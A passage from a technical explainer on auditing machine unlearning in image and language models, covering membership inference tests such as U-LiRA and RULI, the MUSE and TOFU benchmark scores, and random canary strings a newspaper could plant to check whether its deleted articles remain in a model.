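Before unlearning, both attacks were right more than 78% of the time. After unlearning with either of the two best methods of the seven tested, the population attack's accuracy fell below 55%, which an auditor could easily have reported as near-complete forgetting. U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times larger than the population attack's, even though the population attack was trained on the model it was attacking.

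U-LiRA's accuracy on those two methods still can't have been much above 65%, so the methods removed a good part of the signal. One was SCRUB, which pushes the model's predictions on the forget set away from the original ones while keeping its other predictions steady. The other trains further on the retain set while pushing many weights towards zero. The averages also hid failures on individual images, because every method made some of the images it was supposed to delete *easier* to identify.

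Hayes and colleagues concede that the less compute-intensive attack ranked the methods in a similar order to U-LiRA. A developer choosing between two unlearning methods may therefore not need U-LiRA. But a ranking can't show whether the best method is good enough, which a certificate has to establish.

U-LiRA can fail too. In a constructed example, the deleted losses formed two clusters with nearly the same overall mean and variance as the unseen losses. The normal curves fitted to the two sets were almost identical, so U-LiRA was right only about 58% of the time. A method that estimated the actual shape of each distribution was right nearly 80% of the time. Hayes and colleagues note that a developer could easily produce this two-cluster pattern in a model without any retraining. An auditor should therefore plot the reference losses before trusting the fitted curves.

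### Language models and over-suppression

For the language experiment, Hayes and colleagues fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2 on 1,000 ordinary prompts and responses plus 300 planted examples: 100 random strings, 100 invented private facts such as a person's salary, and 100 false answers to simple questions. After 15 passes through the data, the model could recite all the planted examples. The researchers then made it unlearn one group of 100 at a time, either by raising its loss on that group or by training it further on other data.

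U-LiRA's accuracy never fell below 80% on the private facts or the false answers. On the random strings, further training on other data nearly worked after two passes, when the losses roughly matched those of models that had never seen the strings. But more passes pushed the losses above that level, and by the tenth pass U-LiRA identified deleted strings as well as it had before unlearning began.

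Running unlearning for longer to be safe can cause over-suppression, where the deleted texts become identifiable by their unusually high loss. Stopping at the right time is difficult because that time differs for each text. Hayes and colleagues tried dropping each random string from the unlearning updates once its loss exceeded the average for strings the model had never seen. The losses of many dropped strings kept rising anyway, probably because the model was learning to give *any* random string a high loss. U-LiRA was still right more than 75% of the time.

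U-LiRA may have reached the 80% figure partly by recognizing that a model had undergone unlearning, whichever text it was testing. The "never seen" models in this experiment had trained only on the 1,000 ordinary examples. They had not gone through unlearning, and they lacked the 200 planted examples that stayed in the other models' training data. This explanation is plausible because *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* reports that a simple classifier can tell from a language model's outputs whether it has undergone unlearning, with over 90% accuracy even on prompts unrelated to the deleted material. The image experiment doesn't have this problem, since its "never seen" models had each unlearned 200 other images.

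### Two comparisons instead of one

An auditor can avoid the confusion by testing separately whether anyone can tell that a text was deleted and whether the model matches a retrained one. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (Naderloui, Yan and colleagues, 2025) does this with a test called RULI. To measure privacy, RULI compares models that deleted an example with models that never saw it but deleted something else. To measure what the paper calls efficacy, it compares models that deleted the example with models retrained without it. RULI also estimates the shape of each distribution instead of assuming a normal curve.

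RULI also changes which examples the auditor tests. Most training examples leave little trace in a model, so an audit of random examples mostly tests ones that were undetectable even before unlearning. Naderloui and colleagues first ran LiRA on ordinary models to find images that were especially vulnerable to detection. They then mixed 600 of these with 600 well-protected ones. They left a third of the mixture out of training, trained the model on the other two thirds, and had it unlearn half of those. They attacked only the vulnerable images. The table gives true positive rates at a false positive rate of 1% on CIFAR-10, averaged over ten runs.

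| Unlearning method | Attack | Images attacked | Deleted or never seen? | Unlearned or retrained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCRUB | U-LiRA | Random, from one class | 1.13% | – |
| SCRUB | U-LiRA | Vulnerable | 8.6% | – |
| SCRUB | RULI | Random, from one class | 1.7% | 7.0% |
| SCRUB | RULI | Vulnerable | 11.8% | 8.8% |
| Sparsity | U-LiRA | Random, from one class | 0.5% | – |
| Sparsity | U-LiRA | Vulnerable | 1.6% | – |
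| Sparsity | RULI | Random, from one class | 1.37% | 18.0% |
| Sparsity | RULI | Vulnerable | 1.4% | 23.3% |

For SCRUB, most of the improvement came from choosing vulnerable images, and less came from the new attack. With the sparsity method, someone who had only the unlearned model could hardly tell which images had been deleted, but the model's behaviour on those images differed clearly from a retrained model's. RULI told the two models apart correctly 81.1% of the time on the vulnerable images. An auditor who tested only privacy would therefore have passed a method that doesn't come close to reproducing retraining.

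The attack's success also depends on what else is in the forget set. With another unlearning method, which raises the loss on the forget set and then repairs the model on the retain set, RULI caught 6% of vulnerable images when the developer deleted only vulnerable images, and 22.75% when the developer deleted them along with protected ones. Naderloui and colleagues suspect that averaging the updates over a mixed batch makes them too weak to remove the strongly memorized examples. A newspaper's archive is probably a similar mix, with a few distinctive articles among thousands of routine ones.

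RULI also detected up to 54% of deleted seven-token sequences, at a false positive rate of 1%, in small language models fine-tuned on Wikipedia text.

Du, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning*, went further and created their own vulnerable texts. They fine-tuned models of about 1.3 billion parameters to classify comments by the writer's age or income, and gave the audited comments the wrong labels. A model can guess a correct label by generalizing from other comments, but it will hardly ever produce a particular wrong label with confidence unless it trained on that comment with that label. Their test, U-LiRA+, applies the same statistics as U-LiRA to these mislabelled comments.

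At a false positive rate of 0.1%, ordinary U-LiRA detected 21.01% of texts on one model before unlearning and 1.63% after the developer's procedure raised their loss. U-LiRA+ still detected 17.23% after unlearning. Retraining did remove the mislabelled texts, which suggests the test responds to real traces. These rates may be imprecise, because each forget set in this experiment contained only a few dozen texts, and measuring a false positive rate of 0.1% requires thousands of decisions.

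A worst-case test of this kind can show that an unlearning procedure fails on some texts. It can't show how much of a particular newspaper's archive remains in the model, because few articles are as hard for the model to predict as a deliberately wrong label. But passing this test is much harder than passing one that uses random articles.

### Detecting deletion from the weights

All of these attacks use only a model's outputs. When a developer publishes the weights, an attacker can also compute the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks* (Deepak, Mou and colleagues, 2025) tests this on 258 unlearned models. In its benchmark, *FUMA*, a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters unlearns the answer to one question. The attacker receives five questions without their answers and has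 to pick the one whose answer was unlearned. Random guessing is right 20% of the time.

| Signal | Correct, with questions on mixed topics | Correct, with questions on one topic |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the question | 19.8% | 14.8% |
| Size of the gradient | 40.5% | 34.6% |
| Gradient in the added layers relative to the rest | 99.0% | 99.0% |

The "added layers" come from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a low-compute form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of extra ones. The attack that reached 99% compares the gradient in those extra weights with the gradient elsewhere. It also identified the deleted question among 2,878 candidates 90% of the time, by first narrowing the search to three topics.

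The 99% figure shows how much evidence unlearning can leave in the weights, but the conditions favoured the attacker. The developer ran 600 passes on a single question, and the attacker needs to know which weights the unlearning changed. A developer who merged the extra weights into the original ones would at least make the attack harder. The attacker also knew that exactly one candidate had been deleted, so the figure isn't a true positive rate at a known false positive rate.

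The failure of the loss attacks isn't very reassuring either, because the attacker saw only the questions, and the unlearning had mainly changed how the model answered. A newspaper would be in a better position than this attacker because it has the full text of every article.

### When someone has kept the old model

A model retrained from scratch would pass every comparison with a retrained reference. But it can still expose the deleted texts to someone who has a copy of the original model, because retraining raises the loss on those texts and changes it much less on others. Du and colleagues ranked 64 audited texts by this change. Allowing one mistake, they correctly identified an average of 27.55 deleted texts after exact retraining, but only 4.7 when the developer had instead raised the loss on the forget set.

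The two sets of weights can even reveal the deleted text. Du and colleagues deleted one comment out of 1,000 from a Pythia model by raising the model's loss on that comment, then used the difference in weights to reconstruct about 81% of the comment's words. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* describes an attack that extracts deleted data even after exact retraining, if the attacker has the probabilities from both versions of a language model.

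Making an unlearned model indistinguishable from a retrained one therefore protects a text only from people who have the new model and not the old one. A developer can withdraw an old model that it served only through its own interface, but it can't recall copies of weights it has published, so the newspaper should ask whether the old model's weights were published.

### What happens to the data that stays

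Unlearning can also reduce the privacy of people who never asked for deletion. Hayes and colleagues applied U-LiRA to retain-set images before and after unlearning. Membership became easier to infer for more than half of these images with SCRUB and the sparsity method, and for nearly 70% with a method that raises the loss on the forget set while training on the retain set. *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025) also finds that many retained examples become more exposed, again on an image classifier.

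Many unlearning methods train further on the retain set to preserve the model's abilities, and extra passes over any text make it easier to detect. When Hayes and colleagues extended U-LiRA to classify images as retained, deleted or unseen, they found that unlearning had made the retained images the easiest to recognize. Most errors confused deleted images with unseen ones. Hayes and colleagues suggest using differential privacy when training further on the retain set.

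But retraining has a similar side effect. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2022) removed the training images most vulnerable to membership inference and trained again without them. Other images that had been safe then became vulnerable. This may happen when an unusual example loses the few others that resembled it, so the model has to memorize it individually. If the training data includes a newspaper's only two articles on an obscure court case and the developer deletes one, the other may become easier to detect.

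Deletion itself therefore causes some exposure of kept data, even when the developer does it perfectly. To measure the harm from the unlearning procedure alone, an auditor should compare how exposed the kept texts are in the unlearned model and in a retrained one. Hayes and colleagues compared the unlearned model with the original instead, so their results can't separate the effect of the procedure from the effect of deletion. But they deleted only 200 random images from 25,000, so the procedure's extra training seems the more likely explanation for most of the exposure they saw.

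Unlearning can also damage a model's memory of data it should keep. Naderloui and colleagues tested vulnerable images in the retain set, which the model can classify correctly only if it has memorized them. Retrained models classified 96.19% of these images correctly, while unlearned models averaged 64.67%. This result is compatible with the finding by Hayes and colleagues that kept data becomes more exposed, because they looked at all kept images of one class and this result covers only the most strongly memorized images. An auditor who reports a single average for the retain set could miss both effects.

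### Does SMI prove that deleted texts look different?

As mentioned earlier, Sun and colleagues claim to prove that deleted and unseen examples differ in feature space, so that ordinary attacks are bound to misjudge unlearning. Their theorem gives an upper limit on an attack's error rate when it judges deleted examples:

error on deleted examples ≤ error on the attack's own training examples + statistical error + √(½ · D∞).

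Here D∞ is the logarithm of the largest ratio of a feature value's frequency among the examples the attack learned from to its frequency among the deleted examples. The last term is larger when the two groups differ more.

This theorem doesn't prove what Sun and colleagues conclude from it. It gives an upper limit on the error, and the actual error may be far smaller. It also takes any difference between deleted and unseen examples as given, without showing that they differ.

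The last term can be large even when forgetting is perfect. Suppose the attack learned from equal numbers of members and non-members, and that the feature value most typical of members is three times as common among them as among non-members. If the deleted examples are distributed exactly like non-members, the largest ratio is (3 + 1)/2 = 2, and the last term is √(½ · ln 2), or about 0.59. The theorem then allows about 59 percentage points of extra error. The experiments with U-LiRA and RULI are much better evidence than the theorem that deleted examples often look different.

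The audit method that Sun and colleagues propose, Statistical Membership Inference (SMI), doesn't depend on the theorem. It treats the features of the forget set as a mixture in which a share ρ looks like non-members and the rest looks like members, and reports the best-fitting ρ as the share forgotten. This is in tension with their own argument, because if deleted examples occupy positions of their own, no mixture of members and non-members will describe them.

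SMI can misclassify over-suppression as complete forgetting. Suppose members have an average loss of 2.5, non-members 2.6 and over-suppressed texts 2.86. A simple version of SMI that matched these averages would give a ρ of 3.6. Since ρ can't exceed 1, the estimate would be capped at 1, which means complete forgetting. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture assumption can fail, and that a forged unlearning process produced estimates of ρ far above 10. They suggest treating such values as a warning, so an auditor should check the estimate before restricting it to the range from 0 to 1.

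In Sun and colleagues' experiments on image classifiers, the better of two SMI variants gave fully retrained models a forgetting score of only 90% to 94%. Models unlearned with SCRUB scored 62% to 78%, and models fine-tuned on the retain set scored 55% to 69%. The ordering is plausible, but without a retrained model for comparison, an auditor wouldn't know that a score of 92% is as good as full retraining. Sun and colleagues also judged the competing auditing methods mainly by how close they came to 100% on retrained models, so a method that always reported 100% would have ranked first.

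SMI's great advantage is speed. One audit took about one to four seconds, plus the time to run the data through the model, while training a single reference model took about 41 minutes. SMI needs at least 20 deleted examples per class and can't reliably assess a single document. It is worth testing on language models but is not yet an established way to audit them.

### A score that retraining always passes

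Tu, Hu and Ma (2024), in *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, argue that common attack-based scores can rate even a retrained model poorly. They define unlearning quality through a game in which an attacker tries to tell forget-set texts from held-out ones. The evaluator runs the game twice, swapping the two groups for the second round, so that the developer trains on the texts that were previously held out and then unlearns them.

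Suppose the two groups are a newspaper's 2019 and 2024 articles, and the attacker labels 60% of the 2019 articles and 30% of the 2024 articles "deleted" because of their dates. In the first round, the 2019 articles are the deleted ones, so the attacker has an apparent advantage of 30 points. In the second, the 2024 articles are the deleted ones, so the same guesses score −30. A model retrained without the forget set has seen neither group in either round, so its two results always cancel.

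The quality score is 1 minus the advantage of the strongest possible attacker, which means that exact retraining always scores 1. An (ε, δ)-certificate also guarantees a minimum score of

(4 − 4δ)/(e^ε + 1) − 1.

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, the minimum is about 0.90. Once ε exceeds about 1.1, the formula gives a negative number, so it provides no guarantee.

Under these guarantees, good unlearning produces a high score, but an auditor needs to infer good unlearning from a high score. Nobody can run the strongest possible attack, so the score reflects the best attack that someone tried, and a weak attack will produce a high score even for a model that has forgotten nothing. The score is also an average over texts, so it can be high even when a few texts are badly exposed. The swap does protect against unfair comparison texts, but it requires a second training run.

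### What an auditor can afford

U-LiRA is infeasible at the scale of pre-training for the same reason as LiRA, and it also requires unlearning runs. RULI shares its reference models more efficiently. Naderloui and colleagues estimate that for 1,200 test images, RULI takes about 36 times as much computation as training one reference model, while U-LiRA takes about 270 times as much. But even 36 training runs would cost $3.6 billion at the estimated cost of training GPT-4.

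A developer can reduce the cost by repeating only part of the training. If the disputed articles appeared only in the last 1% of pre-training, the developer could restart from a checkpoint saved before then and repeat the rest, with the articles in some runs and without them in others. Training 90 reference models, as Naderloui and colleagues did, would then cost about $90 million. If the articles were added during fine-tuning, as in the PaLM 2 experiment, the cost could be far lower. In either case, the result applies only to texts the model learned recently.

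For texts spread throughout pre-training, the best affordable substitute for retraining the full-size model is to use a smaller model trained on the same kind of data. With one unlearned model and two retrained ones, an auditor can measure, for each article, how far the unlearned model's loss is from the first retrained model's and how far the two retrained models' losses are from each other. If the retrained models typically differ by 0.1 on an article and the unlearned model typically differs from the first retrained model by 0.3, the unlearning procedure has failed. Because the auditor compares only the sizes of the differences, the test also detects failure on a forget set of articles like A and B, where the errors cancel on average. The result is evidence about the procedure and may not hold for the full-size model.

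A developer who held out some of the newspaper's articles at random before training can compare the full-size model's losses on the deleted, kept and held-out articles. The deleted articles should match the held-out ones in average loss and spread. A higher average points to over-suppression, and a wider spread suggests that unlearning went too far on some articles and not far enough on others. The kept articles should have about the same losses as before unlearning. This comparison needs no extra training, so a developer has little reason to leave it out, but it is a population test, and Hayes and colleagues showed how much such tests can miss. The newspaper can't run the test alone, because only the developer knows which articles were held out.

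## Reading the membership scores in unlearning benchmarks

Developers defending an unlearning method usually cite its score on a public benchmark. Unlike the newspaper, a benchmark's creators choose the texts they fine-tune models on, so they can hold back comparable texts and train a second model without the forget set. Two of the most widely used benchmarks, MUSE and TOFU, report membership in very different ways, and both scores are easy to misread.

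### PrivLeak in MUSE

Shi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, fine-tuned one language model with 7 billion parameters on BBC news articles and another on Harry Potter books, passing over the texts five times. They then tried eight unlearning methods on each. Their privacy score, PrivLeak, runs the Min-K% attack on the forget set and on a holdout set that neither the original nor the retrained model trained on, and compares the result with that of the retrained model:

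PrivLeak = 100 × (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retrained model) / AUC of retrained model.

A good PrivLeak score is close to zero. The sign is confusing because MUSE reverses the usual AUC, using the chance that a random forget-set text looks *less* member-like than a random holdout text. On the news articles, this AUC is near 0 for the original model and 0.47 for the retrained one. A negative PrivLeak therefore means that the model forgot too little, and a positive one means over-suppression.

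Gradient ascent raises the loss on the forget set. One variant adds a penalty that keeps the model's predictions on other articles close to its original ones. It scored −96.1, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.47 × (1 − 0.961), or about 0.02. A second variant trains on the retain set at the same time. It scored +108.1, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.47 × 2.081, or about 0.98. The table converts these scores to the usual AUC.

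| Model (news articles) | PrivLeak | Usual AUC | Score on retain-set questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −99.8 | 0.999 | 55.2 |
| Retrained | 0 | 0.53 | 55.0 |
| Gradient ascent with a penalty | −96.1 | 0.98 | 44.8 |
| Gradient ascent with retain-set training | +108.1 | 0.02 | 27.3 |
| Gradient ascent alone | +5.2 | 0.51 | 0.0 |

An attacker could identify the deleted articles about equally well after either variant by reversing the guesses for the second. Gradient ascent alone had the PrivLeak score closest to zero of all eight methods, but only because it destroyed the model, which could no longer answer any question correctly. Readers should therefore check the retain-set column before PrivLeak.

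The scale also changes from one dataset to another, so the same score may mean different things on each. With a retrained AUC of 0.47, PrivLeak can range from −100 to about +113. On the books dataset, one method scored +56.5, so the retrained AUC there can't be above 0.64. The labels can mislead too, since the MUSE results table marks one score of +109.6 as "under-unlearn".

Shi and colleagues count a PrivLeak score between −5 and +5 as a pass. On the news articles, that allows the AUC to differ from the retrained model's by about 0.024. With 1,000 texts in each group, an AUC near 0.5 has a margin of error of about ±0.025 from sampling alone. The MUSE paper gives confidence intervals for its other scores but not for PrivLeak, and *EvoMU* (2026) warns that the underlying attack can vary considerably between random samples. PrivLeak also uses a population attack, so it can miss errors that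 cancel out across texts.

*GROM* (2026) reports a PrivLeak score of −3.80 for its new method on the news articles, while two older methods score above +100. On the books, the new method scores −0.22, very close to the ideal of zero, but the same model's recitation score, which measures how closely its continuations match the real text, fell from 99.56 to 2.40. In the MUSE experiments, a model that had never trained on the books had a recitation score of 14.3, because any sensible continuation shares some words with the original. The much lower score of 2.40 suggests that the model now responds abnormally to passages from the books, which PrivLeak did not detect.

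### Forget quality in TOFU

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, avoid holdout texts altogether. They had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each, then fine-tuned models on all of them. The unlearning methods had to remove 2, 10 or 20 authors. For each question about a removed author, the evaluator calculates a truth ratio:

R = (average over wrong answers of P(wrong answer)^(1/length)) / P(correct answer)^(1/length).

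Length is measured in tokens, and the exponent stops long answers from looking improbable just because they are long. The correct answer is paraphrased because training may have inflated the probability of the exact wording. For example, one question is about which genre Carmen Montenegro writes in. If the length-adjusted probability is 0.6 for "Historical Fiction" and averages 0.3 for five wrong answers such as "Romance", R is 0.3/0.6, or 0.5. A model that never learned about her should have an R closer to 1.

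The evaluator then collects the truth ratios from the unlearned model and from one retrained model, and compares the two sets with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between their cumulative curves. For example, if 70% of the ratios are below 0.8 in one model and 50% in the other, the largest gap is at least 0.20. The p-value is the chance of a gap at least as large as the one observed if both sets came from the same distribution. TOFU calls the p-value "forget quality" and treats a high one as a sign of strong forgetting.

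But a high p-value means only that the test failed to find a difference. Whether it finds one depends heavily on the number of questions, as the standard approximation for this test shows.

| Authors removed | Questions | p-value for a gap of 0.20 | Smallest gap with a p-value below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 200 | 0.0007 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 400 | 0.0000002 | 0.10 |

The same degree of failure therefore looks like good forgetting when the forget set covers 2 authors and terrible forgetting when it covers 20. The test does detect gross failures. With 400 questions, it separated a model that had unlearned nothing from a retrained one with a p-value of about 2 × 10^−19. Even with 40 questions, none of the four methods that Maini and colleagues tried reached a p-value of 0.05. On the larger forget sets, the models that reached high p-values were unusable.

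The test also assumes two independent samples, but both models answer the same questions. A question that produces a high ratio in one model tends to do so in the other, which brings the curves closer together and makes a high p-value more likely. It also ignores which ratio belongs to which question. Suppose the retrained model has a ratio of 0.5 on half the questions and 1 on the rest, and the unlearned model has the reverse. The p-value is then 1, although the models disagree on every question. With only one retrained model, the evaluator also can't tell how much retrained models normally differ from each other.

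A developer who wants to claim equality should state in advance the largest acceptable difference and show that the true difference is very likely smaller. The reference answer also affects the result. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) finds that forget quality changes substantially when the evaluator uses the original answer instead of the paraphrase. A newspaper worried about verbatim copying would want the evaluator to use the original answer.

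Readers also need to check which version of these numbers a table contains. Some papers report the base-10 logarithm of the p-value, so 0 is the best possible score and −19 is a very poor one. *OpenUnlearning* redefines the truth ratio so that a higher value means more remaining knowledge, the reverse of the original definition.

### Could date or source separate the comparison texts?

None of these benchmarks needs a blind baseline to raise the first suspicions, because their descriptions already show how the creators chose the texts.

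The news part of MUSE looks sound. All the articles were published by the BBC after August 2023, and Shi and colleagues divided them at random into forget, retain and holdout sets, so neither date nor source should separate the forget set from the holdout set. The retrained model's AUC of 0.47, close to the 0.5 expected by chance, fits this.

The scores on the books are more doubtful. The forget and holdout sets both contain text from Harry Potter books, while the retain set comes from a fan wiki. If the holdout set consists of whole volumes, a bag-of-words classifier could recognize them by characters who don't appear in the forget set. In the published results, gradient ascent alone produced a model that scored zero on recitation and on every set of questions, yet its PrivLeak was −25.0. This ruined model and the retrained model therefore can't both have had an AUC of 0.5, so the attack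 must have partly separated the two sets of books on at least one of them. A difference between the texts is a likely explanation, although the ruined model may also have kept some trace of its training. Comparing with a retrained model corrects for a difference between the texts only if that difference affects both models equally.

This problem can't affect TOFU's forget quality, because both models answer identical questions. But *OpenUnlearning* adds ordinary membership attacks to TOFU, and these need a holdout set. Its researchers created one later by generating new fictional authors with the same prompts and the same version of GPT-4. Small changes in the prompt can still make the two batches differ, even though publication dates don't matter for invented people. In an early trial by Maini and colleagues, a simpler prompt produced authors mostly born in the 1970s, with book titles full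 of words like "echoes" and "whispers". If the two batches were given different attributes, their vocabulary might differ too. A bag-of-words test could quickly check for this, provided all 20 questions about an author stay together when the data is split.

### Testing the tests

*OpenUnlearning* tested twelve metrics on models with a known history. It first measured each metric's faithfulness, which is how well its score separates 30 models trained on the forget set's facts from 30 models trained without them. It then applied two stress tests to about 400 unlearned models with a billion parameters each.

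The first was quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision and adds no new information. A metric does badly if it detects more of the deleted material after quantization than before. The second was relearning, in which the researchers trained the models on the forget set again. A metric does badly if it shows the unlearned model recovering the material faster than a retrained model learns it. All scores run from 0 to 1.

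| Metric | Faithfulness | Quantization | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Zlib attack | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Min-K% attack | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Loss attack | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Min-K%++ attack | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

Extraction strength measures how little of an answer the model needs before it can complete the rest. The membership attacks were good at recognizing models that had learned the facts, but much worse at predicting whether apparent forgetting would last. *OpenUnlearning* warns against relying on these attacks alone. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), which tested 13 metrics on a model that handles both images and text, also ranked Min-K%++ last.

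These robustness scores partly reflect the unlearning methods. If quantization brings a deleted fact back, the earlier membership score may have been accurate for the model before quantization, missing only what remained hidden in the weights. The researchers also tested each metric only on models that counted as unlearned by that metric, so the set of models differed between metrics. Even so, an auditor should test the quantized version too, because users routinely quantize models to run them on cheaper hardware.

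*OpenUnlearning* also ranks eight unlearning methods, and its memorization column is easy to misread. A higher score there means less remaining knowledge. A method called GradDiff scores 0.97, compared with 0.31 for the retrained model, but its privacy score is 0.003 because the resulting model behaves so differently from the retrained model on the forget set. Each column is best read against the retrained model's score.

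### Are the benchmarks themselves worth trusting?

Two papers from 2025 criticize the benchmarks more broadly. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng et al.) argues that some evaluations add information to the model they are testing, and that results depend on the task. *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks Are Weak Measures of Progress* (Thaker et al.) argues that benchmarks make progress look better than it is. Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026) summarize both arguments in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* and add some evidence of their own.

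A serious problem with relearning tests is that they can add information to the model. If an evaluator trains an unlearned model on some of the deleted facts and the model then answers correctly, the training may have taught it those facts rather than uncovered them. The relearning test in *OpenUnlearning* partly addresses this by giving a retrained model the same training and comparing how fast the two models improve, but this works only when a retrained model exists.

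Experiments by Khan and colleagues support the concern about tasks. The researchers unlearned multiple-choice science questions from models that handle both images and text. When they changed the order of the answer options, the unlearned models still answered 25% of the supposedly forgotten questions correctly, compared with 6% for the retrained reference.

They also checked whether a membership score indicates how close an unlearned model is to a retrained one. Across 234 unlearned models, the correlation between the attack's advantage over guessing and the distance from the retrained model was −0.14, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.33 to 0.06. They measured distance only by accuracy on the forget and retain questions, so a finer measure might have shown a stronger link. But accuracy and internal activations also disagreed with each other. Of the 170 models that still worked well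 on retained data, 132 had moved closer to the retrained model's accuracy, while 159 had moved further from its internal activations.

*OpenUnlearning* largely accepts the criticism by Thaker and colleagues. It concedes that the benchmarks may not reflect how real models learn and unlearn, and that the split between forget and retain sets needs scrutiny. It also replaces TOFU's original questions with paraphrases, because testing on the training questions can inflate the scores.

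That improves the test but leaves a larger gap between the benchmarks and the newspaper's case. MUSE and TOFU both fine-tune a model for five passes shortly before unlearning, so their results may not carry over to texts that appeared once in pre-training. Benchmark results are useful for rejecting bad methods, but they are weak evidence about whether a commercial model has forgotten articles scattered through its pre-training data.

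### Does "auditability" measure forgetting?

A newer score is meant to provide evidence that a deletion took place. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) develops the proposal for auditable unlearning mentioned in the first section. It reports that none of eleven existing methods met every requirement. Its summary table for TOFU's largest forget set rates each method on forgetting, performance on retained data, resistance to an attacker who sees only the model's responses, and auditability.

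The pattern of failures depends on model size. On a model with 3 billion parameters, the unlearning method SatImp scored 0.485 for forgetting and 0.755 for auditability. On one with 8 billion, it scored 0.919 and 1.000, and its main weakness was leakage to the attacker. A cross in the summary table therefore applies to one model and may not hold for others.

To calculate auditability, the developer compares the original and unlearned models on each answer:

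G = average over the answer's tokens of (ln p_original − ln p_unlearned).

G is large if unlearning made the answer much less probable. Auditability is the AUC for separating the forget set from the retain set by G. Suppose unlearning lowers the probability of every token in the forget set's answers from 0.80 to 0.79 and changes nothing else. G is then about 0.013 for every answer in the forget set and 0 for every answer in the retain set, so auditability is a perfect 1, although the model has forgotten practically nothing.

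Similarly, in the experiments, plain gradient ascent had an auditability score of 0.983 but a forgetting score of only 0.275 on the 8-billion-parameter model and the smallest TOFU forget set. The forgetting score is the average share of an answer's new content words that are missing from the model's response, so the model still produced most of those words.

Auditability therefore measures selective change. If the original model had clearly learned the texts, a low score is good evidence that the unlearning failed, because real forgetting would have lowered the probability the model assigns to them. A high score doesn't show that the unlearning succeeded. The reported scores are somewhat inflated, because Tiwary and colleagues calculate four versions of the gap and report the best one for each method, chosen using the evaluation data. For GradDiff, three versions gave an AUC of 1.0 and the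 fourth gave 0.0.

GapWiden, the first part of the proposed remedy, trains the model directly on the audit score. It raises the average gap on deleted answers to 6, which makes a typical token about 400 times less probable than before. That target doesn't come from a retrained model, so it can lead to over-suppression. After this training, a high audit score shows mainly that the developer optimized for it. GapWiden also made deleted material easier for an attacker to recognize. For one method, the distance between the attack's AUC and chance rose from 0.11 to 0.26.

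The second part, GapVeil, hides this from users by having the original model draft each response instead. The system calculates the gap between the two models on that draft and gives the draft to the user if the gap is small. Otherwise, the original model tries again with the content words of the rejected drafts blocked, up to three more times. If every draft fails, the user receives the one with the smallest gap.

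The deployed system therefore still runs on weights trained on the deleted data, and uses the unlearned model only as a detector to filter outputs. This may reduce how often users see the deleted material, but a developer who used it could not truthfully tell the newspaper that its articles were no longer in the model that answers customers. The good forgetting scores describe the filtered output, and the filter cannot guarantee that deleted material stays out of it, because the system sends a response even when every draft has failed.

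In one published example, the original model described an invented author, Hina Ameen, as a faculty member at the University of Karachi, while the filtered system denied that she had ties to any educational institution. For a real person, this would have replaced a true statement with a false one. In another example, the filtered system still said that a different author's books were used in teaching, but it changed the wording and left out the titles. The filter can also block answers it should allow when the deleted and retained texts are similar. On the MUSE news articles, the full procedure lowered the average score on retained data from 0.569 to 0.380.

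Keeping the original model in service also creates a security risk. Tiwary and colleagues acknowledge that someone who obtained the weights might exploit the gap to extract the data that users asked to delete, and they warn against using the method for models with published weights. Because the weights must stay secret, the newspaper can't calculate the audit score itself and has to trust the developer's figure.

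## Planting random text to get a known error rate

A newspaper that prepares before training can test whether a model was trained on its articles without trusting a score the developer calculates. Before it publishes an article, it can draw a random string, add it to the page, and keep a list of the strings it could have drawn instead. A model trained without the article is no more likely to favour the real string than any other on the list. The newspaper therefore knows the test's false positive rate without training any models, which isn't possible with an ordinary attack on a finished commercial model.

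### The rank test

Zhang and colleagues give the example of a news site that adds a random nine-digit identifier, such as 456-844-200, to each article. The site can hide it in the page's code, where a scraper will collect it but readers won't see it. After the developer releases a model, the site measures the model's loss on every possible identifier and flags the article as training data if its real identifier is among the k with the lowest loss.

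If there are N possible identifiers, the false positive rate is at most k/N. The proof is short:

1. Take any model whose training did not depend on the identifier. Its losses on the N identifiers are fixed numbers, so their ranking is fixed too.
2. At most k identifiers can be in the top k.
3. The newspaper drew its identifier uniformly at random, so the chance that it drew one of those k is at most k/N.
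4. This holds for every such model, so it also holds on average over all the models that the developer's training might have produced.

With a billion possible identifiers, requiring the real one to rank in the top ten million gives a false positive rate of at most 1%. To save queries, the newspaper can compare the real identifier with 999 others drawn at random. An unrelated model then has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking the real one first.

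The proof requires the identifier to be drawn at random, and the rest of the training data not to depend on which one was drawn. A meaningless string meets the second condition better than a headline would, because nobody quotes it. The proof assumes nothing else about the training data, and nothing about the model's design, so it covers the "bad model" described earlier, which had an unusually low loss on one text for no good reason. Such a model may have a very low loss on one identifier, but the newspaper is very unlikely to have drawn that one.

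### Checking a deletion

Suppose the newspaper planted one canary in each of 200 articles and drew each canary from its own list of 1,000 strings. In the original model, 150 of the canaries rank first in their lists. The newspaper asks the developer to delete all 200 articles and then repeats the test.

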